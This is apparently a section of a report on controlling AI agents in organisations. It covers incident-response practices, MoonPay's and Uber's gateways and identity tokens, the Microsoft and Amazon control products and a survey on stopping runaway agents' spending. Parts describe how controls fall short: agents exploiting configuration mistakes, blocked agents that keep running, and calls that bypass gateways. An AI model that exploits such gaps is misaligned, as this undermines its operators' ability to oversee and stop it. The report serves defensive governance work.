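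The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that the focus is on models that are not yet in use or that have reduced safeguards. A retailer with a refund agent is not the main audience, although according to the document the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. In its own announcement, NSA (2026) strongly encourages every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices.

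The table groups the practices by stage. The suggestions for the retailer are not from the agencies.

| Stage | Practices | What the retailer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Prepare the organisation and its staff | Limit the agent's access, and rehearse stopping it |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Compare payments with records every night, and plant a false payment to test the alarm |
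| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Save the traces, and use the kill switch |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Fix the cause and repeat the release tests |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly | Tell affected customers, and check which reports the law requires |

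Most of the advice on preparation carries over easily. The agencies recommend giving agents only the access they need, stating clearly what the task includes and excludes, and allowing network connections only to approved addresses where possible. They also advise organisations to decide in advance how to respond to particular scenarios, automate those responses and score incidents by severity. The retailer could decide, for example, to refer a single wrong refund to a clerk but to stop the agent if a customer's address is leaked.

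The agencies also pay attention to near-misses, or events that could easily have become incidents. For the retailer, one example would be a night when the policy engine blocks forty gift card refund requests.

The agencies advise advanced laboratories to design security controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in a system's settings. This advice also applies to ordinary companies. The assistant that switched to a personal mailbox did something similar, though with the employee's approval. Other recommendations matter less to a retailer. If it rents the model and never holds the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it doesn't need to watch for agents copying them.

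Johnson also reports that the agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of METR, which evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because there is too much data for people to read. The retailer's job is easier because a fixed limit in the payment system and a nightly comparison of two lists don't need AI.

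According to Johnson, the agencies want senior executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after someone has explained the risks to them. That would be excessive for a $180 refund. The retailer could let any clerk stop the agent but require both its owner and someone who didn't build it to approve a restart. Stopping the agent by mistake delays refunds by a few hours, whereas restarting it too early could repeat the original harm.

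The six agencies' earlier guidance is for a wider range of organisations and is stricter about what agents should do, advising their use only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The refund agent probably wouldn't qualify, because it moves money and reads personal data. The retailer could follow the advice more closely by having the agent draft refunds for clerks to approve, although the agent would still read personal data. If the retailer lets the agent pay refunds anyway, its main protection is the daily limit, which caps the loss at $3,000 but doesn't limit how many addresses could leak.

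More official advice is likely, since NIST lists an update of its general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents as future work. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the October practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The practices do include coordinating with affected parties and setting up a channel for outsiders to report incidents, but they are voluntary. The retailer could provide such a channel at little cost by including in every email from the agent a way to reach a clerk who can stop it.

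## Control planes in use: deployments and surveys

A few companies have published accounts of the control planes they run. MoonPay bought its system from a supplier, while Uber built its own in stages over about two years. Both accounts come from people with a stake in the result and give more detail on what the system covers than on what it has prevented.

### MoonPay

MoonPay, a payments company, moves funds between ordinary money and digital assets for more than 30 million customers. Its account of its control plane appears in the Agentic AI Foundation's *AI Governance in Regulated Industry*, published in September 2026. MoonPay wrote the account with Speakeasy, a foundation member that sold MoonPay the control plane.

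MoonPay's security team first tried to control AI use through employees' web browsers. This stopped being enough when employees used MCP to connect assistants directly to email, calendars and messaging systems. The company had approved the assistants, but the security team had no reliable list of their connections and no record of what agents did through them. The team then took four steps:

1. It listed its requirements. It wanted to see all AI use, to have one system for Claude, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and to block unapproved MCP servers.
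2. It tried Speakeasy's product on its own agents for 30 days, using criteria it had written beforehand. For example, the product had to detect card and health data accurately and export its records to MoonPay's security software.
3. It connected the product to the company's login system, put its own MCP servers behind the gateway and began recording tool calls.
4. It extended the system to the whole company in a single rollout.

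The gateway grants permissions by server, tool and team, and it blocks unapproved servers by default. The product can also check for card data, passwords, prompt injection and destructive commands. A customer can run these checks in log-only mode first and turn on blocking later.

The system has covered more than 200 MCP servers, 5,000 connections and 60,000 agent sessions. These figures measure how much MoonPay uses it. Judging how well it works would also require knowing how many harmful actions it blocked, how many legitimate ones it blocked by mistake, and how accurately it detected card data in the trial.

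The account presents it as a success that most employees barely noticed the change. This helps adoption, but employees would also notice little if the checks seldom blocked anything. MoonPay lists "detection and response policies" as part of its next phase, so much of the blocking may not have started yet. The case is good evidence that a company can start recording its agents' activity within weeks, but weaker evidence that the system stops bad actions. MoonPay's requirements didn't include spending limits or tests of how well the agents do their work.

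### Uber

Uber started with a gateway for models, described in *Navigating the LLM Landscape* (2024). Teams had been connecting to models in different ways, and the gateway gave them a single route to models from OpenAI, Google and Uber itself. Uber's security team reviews each use before granting access, and the gateway keeps logs that show each team's costs. By July 2024, nearly 30 teams were using it, and it handled 16 million requests a month.

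The gateway also replaces names, phone numbers and other personal details with placeholders before a request leaves the company, then restores them in the reply. This could take several seconds on a request of a few thousand tokens, until Uber switched to a model that cut the delay by more than 80%. The replacement can also remove information needed to answer the request. For example, "Who is George Washington?" becomes a question about "ANONYMIZED_NAME_0". The retailer's refund agent would have similar trouble if a customer signed one email "Jon" and the next "John", because it would see two unrelated placeholders.

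Uber reports in the same post that it generates about 20 million summaries of customer-support conversations a week. That is more than five times the gateway's stated traffic, even though the support team had decided to send its requests through the gateway. The figures may come from different dates, or one request may produce several summaries. A company can look for agents that bypass its gateway by comparing its own usage figures with the gateway's traffic.

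In early 2025 Uber launched a platform for building agents and began making its internal services available through MCP. It then needed a second gateway, between agents and those services. The Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP*, which is based on a talk two Uber managers gave in April 2026, describes this gateway. Uber has more than 10,000 internal services, and a language model turns their existing technical descriptions into MCP tools. The owners of each service decide which tools to offer and can correct the descriptions. Every change goes through a security scan before release.

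This gateway removes personal information from what the tools return, blocks agents from changing critical services and logs the requests it allows. Developers can also fix the value of a tool's input so that the model doesn't have to guess it. The retailer could set the currency of every refund this way.

The third layer deals with identity. *Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents* (Mathew, Borole and Huang, 2026) gives an example in which an engineer asks one agent to look into an alert. That agent hands the job to a second, which hands it to a third, which proposes a change to the alert's settings. Uber's records used to show only the third agent. Now, for each handoff, a central service issues the agent a new token that lasts a few minutes and lists the engineer and every agent so far. Before issuing the token, the service checks the registry to confirm that the agent is allowed to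 run where it is running.

In measurements over a few days in spring 2026, issuing a token took less than 40 milliseconds in 99% of cases. At that speed, thirty handoffs in a row would usually add no more than about 1.2 seconds. The figure excludes the gateway's own checks, but it suggests that a large company can identify its agents at every step without slowing them much.

Uber considered using a proxy between its agents to handle the tokens. It instead put the code in its standard toolkit for building agents, partly because the agent's own program has the context that the token needs to carry. But agents built earlier don't have this code, and Uber was still converting them in May 2026. It planned to add permissions that change with the situation, human approval and a single place for all policies later.

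By April, Uber's agents were carrying out 60,000 tasks a week. Like MoonPay's totals, this figure measures use. Uber was still planning to add quality scores for tools at that point. In August the vendor Port reported that Uber was continuously testing its "skills", which are reusable instructions for agents, and sending the results to the skills' authors. Uber's registry had 2,500 skills.

None of this kept Uber's spending under control. Fortune (2026) cites reports that the company used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, after ranking teams by how much they used the tools. Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). That cap only loosely limits total spending, because 5,000 engineers who each reached it on one tool would spend $7.5 million a month.

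DoorDash has also built a central gateway. Kodwani and Vlasov (2026) explain in *How DoorDash Built a Centralized Gateway for AI Agent-Tool Access* that MCP standardised the form of a tool call but left important questions about running agents in production unanswered.

Neither MoonPay nor Uber compares results with and without its controls. The comparisons described earlier, such as the test of enforcement by Yu and colleagues, used simulated customers. To make a similar comparison on real work, a company could run its checks in log-only mode for a month, have staff judge a sample of the flagged actions, then turn on blocking for half of its teams and compare how often each half has to correct an agent's mistake. Uber could also have compared the agents it had converted with those it had not yet converted, although the agents it converted first may have differed in other ways.

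### What Microsoft and Amazon offer

Most companies will buy controls from a supplier they already use. Microsoft's product, Agent 365, went on general sale in May 2026. By November, according to Microsoft (2026), customers had registered more than 50 million agents in it. Some of Microsoft's tools create registry entries automatically, so the count doesn't show how many agents are in use or how many anyone has reviewed. *IM Agent365 Partner Playcard*, a sheet from the distributor Ingram Micro, lists the price as $15 per user per month, so a retailer buying it for 1,000 employees would pay $180,000 a year.

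Amazon's equivalent is Bedrock AgentCore, whose gateway checks tool calls against rules written in Cedar. In December 2026, AWS added a preview of Greenlight, a service that turns a company's written procedures into rules for agents. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that Greenlight also looks for gaps and conflicts in the rules, including combinations of access that could lead to an unintended action. It might flag the refund agent's access to both customer accounts and email, although the agent needs both.

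The table compares the two products as of early December 2026.

| | Microsoft Agent 365 | Amazon Bedrock AgentCore |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Lists agents with their owners and tools, and flags those without an owner | Lists agents and tools, with a process for approving entries |
| Policy enforcement | Access rules, plus security software that can block unsafe behaviour | Rules checked on every call that goes through the gateway |
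| Hard budgets | Spending forecasts in preview, which don't stop an agent | Spending limits announced in December for Bedrock, the wider service |
| Records | What an agent was asked and what it did, on supported platforms | Audit logs for the registry |
| Testing | Evaluations, which Microsoft treats as a separate domain | Quality evaluations, announced in late 2025 |
| Reach over other suppliers' agents | Gives identities to agents from Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others, in preview | Covers agents that use its gateway, however their developers built them |

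The details of Amazon's registry come from AiSeek's *AWS Agent Registry launches in GovCloud US‑West* (2026), and the details of its evaluations come from an AWS announcement linked in Jinno's *Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. Faisal's *AWS re:Invent* (2026), a short news report, mentions the spending limits but not how strictly they work, so customers would need to check whether the limits reject requests or only send a warning.

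A control can also do less than its name suggests. Pentyala (2026) explains that pressing "Block" in Agent 365 stops employees from installing or using an agent. But if the agent was built with SharePoint or with Microsoft Foundry, a platform for developers, blocking affects only whether people can find it in Copilot Chat. If the refund agent ran on Foundry and took its work from an email inbox, it might keep paying refunds after staff had blocked it. Blocking worked this way in May, when Microsoft (2026) was planning a preview of controls that block agents while they run. This may have changed since, so the retailer should test it.

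OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also run platforms for agents. OpenAI and Anthropic offer the hard spending limits described earlier, but each company's limit covers only its own service. A retailer that sets a limit of $5,000 a month with each of these two companies could spend up to $10,000 a month in total.

The platforms are starting to overlap. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announces that customers can build agents with Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents and keep them inside their own AWS environment. Microsoft is extending its agent identities to Claude Managed Agents and expects to finish in December. One agent might therefore have settings from Anthropic, credentials from AWS and an identity from Microsoft. If the retailer cancels only the Microsoft identity, the agent could still access any system that accepts the AWS credentials.

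### A survey of 107 companies

The technology news site VentureBeat surveyed 107 companies about the platforms they use to run agents and published the results in August (Plumb, 2026, *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*). The respondents were mostly engineers, product managers and heads of data or AI. The median company used three platforms, and only 15% used one.

On spending, the answers were:

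| Main way of controlling agents' spending | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Limits built into the platform | 30% |
| The company's own gateway | 25% |
| Sending work to cheaper models | About 25% |
| Checking logs afterwards | 21% |

The headline comes from the last row, the companies that learn about a runaway agent only after it has spent the money. Sending work to cheaper models, as companies in the third row do, doesn't stop a runaway agent either. The shares add up to about 100%, so each company probably gave only one answer, and some in the third row may also have a spending limit. The share that can't stop a runaway agent could therefore be anywhere from 21% to 46%, or higher if some companies in the first row have mistaken alerts for hard limits.

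The sample is also small, so even if VentureBeat had chosen the companies at random, the 21% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. In the survey from a month earlier, companies spent most on tools for designing workflows. In August those tools came third at 19%, behind monitoring at 31% and security at 30%. Companies seldom change their spending that quickly, so much of the difference probably comes from who happened to answer.

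About 35% of the companies also said that no more than a quarter of their systems were real agents that carried out multi-step work, and that most were basic assistants. Some of the companies without a way to stop a runaway agent may therefore not yet have any agents that could get out of control.

Employees can probably report accurately which products their company has bought. They are less likely to know whether an untested spending limit works, and they can't count agents that nobody has listed. Before its project, MoonPay's security team didn't know how many MCP servers its employees were using.

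### Built-in controls or a separate layer

A company can use the controls in each platform where its agents run, or put its own layer between all of its agents and the systems they use. The first choice benefits platform suppliers, and the second benefits gateway sellers. Microsoft and Amazon increasingly want to supply the shared layer as well. Hinchcliffe (2026) writes in *AWS Finally Brings the AI Fight* that "AWS wants to govern the work, not just supply the compute."

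Built-in controls are easier to start with because the platform already identifies which agent is running and handles its requests. Langfuse's *What is an AI gateway?* advises against a separate gateway for models when a company has one provider, one team and moderate traffic. A gateway would add some delay, a system to maintain and another point of failure. This advice deserves some weight because Langfuse sells a gateway and is advising against its interest.

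The case for a separate layer gets stronger with each platform a company adds. If the retailer has refund agents on three platforms and sets a daily limit of $3,000 on each, the agents could pay out $9,000 a day without breaking any rule. A manager who wants to forbid refunds on gift cards would have to make the change on all three platforms, possibly in three policy languages.

The vendor PolicyLayer similarly argues that Amazon's policies govern only the agents that a company builds and runs inside AgentCore, and it sells a product for the rest. AWS says the policies cover every action that goes through its gateway, however the agent was built. Either way, they don't cover calls that bypass the gateway. PolicyLayer's product also works at a gateway and has the same weakness, so buying a separate layer doesn't guarantee better coverage.

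*Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), from the analyst firm Frontier, assesses 23 products and separates how many systems a product can list from how many it can control. A product may show every agent in a company but be able to stop only a few. Another may block tool calls reliably without identifying the business rule involved. Agent 365 was an example of the first kind in May, when it listed Foundry agents that its "Block" button only partly affected. Frontier worked from public documents and didn't test the products, and it warns that a lack of public evidence doesn't prove a feature is missing.

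Suppliers of both kinds can lock a customer in. Cedar is open source, which should make rules easier to move, though the refund rule in AWS's documentation contains AWS's own names for the user, the tool and the gateway. Rewriting those names in one rule takes minutes, but replacing the agents' identities, the connections to every tool and the format of past records would take much longer. A customer leaving an independent vendor would face the same work. Many companies could soon face it, since 67% told VentureBeat they planned to change platforms within a year.

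In a VentureBeat survey, 53% of companies expected their main control plane by the end of 2026 to be a mixture, 14% a provider's service, 13% their own system and 11% an outside product independent of the model providers. More companies were concerned about limits on security and permissions (37%) than about lock-in (23%).

A company can also run open-source software. AWS's *Governing AI Assets at Scale with MCP Gateway and Registry* describes a gateway and registry in which the IT department keeps a central list of approved tools and each business unit adds its own. The software has no licence fee, but the company needs staff to run and update it, and Amazon still gains if the company runs it on Amazon's cloud.

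MoonPay and Uber both chose a shared layer, but this doesn't show that everyone should. MoonPay had to cover four families of AI tools in a regulated business, and Uber has thousands of engineers and more than 10,000 services. The retailer has one refund agent on one platform, so the platform's own controls are probably enough for now. It should still put the $3,000 limit in its payment system, so that it also covers agents on any platform the retailer adds later. It should also regularly export its registry and execution records in a format that other software can read.
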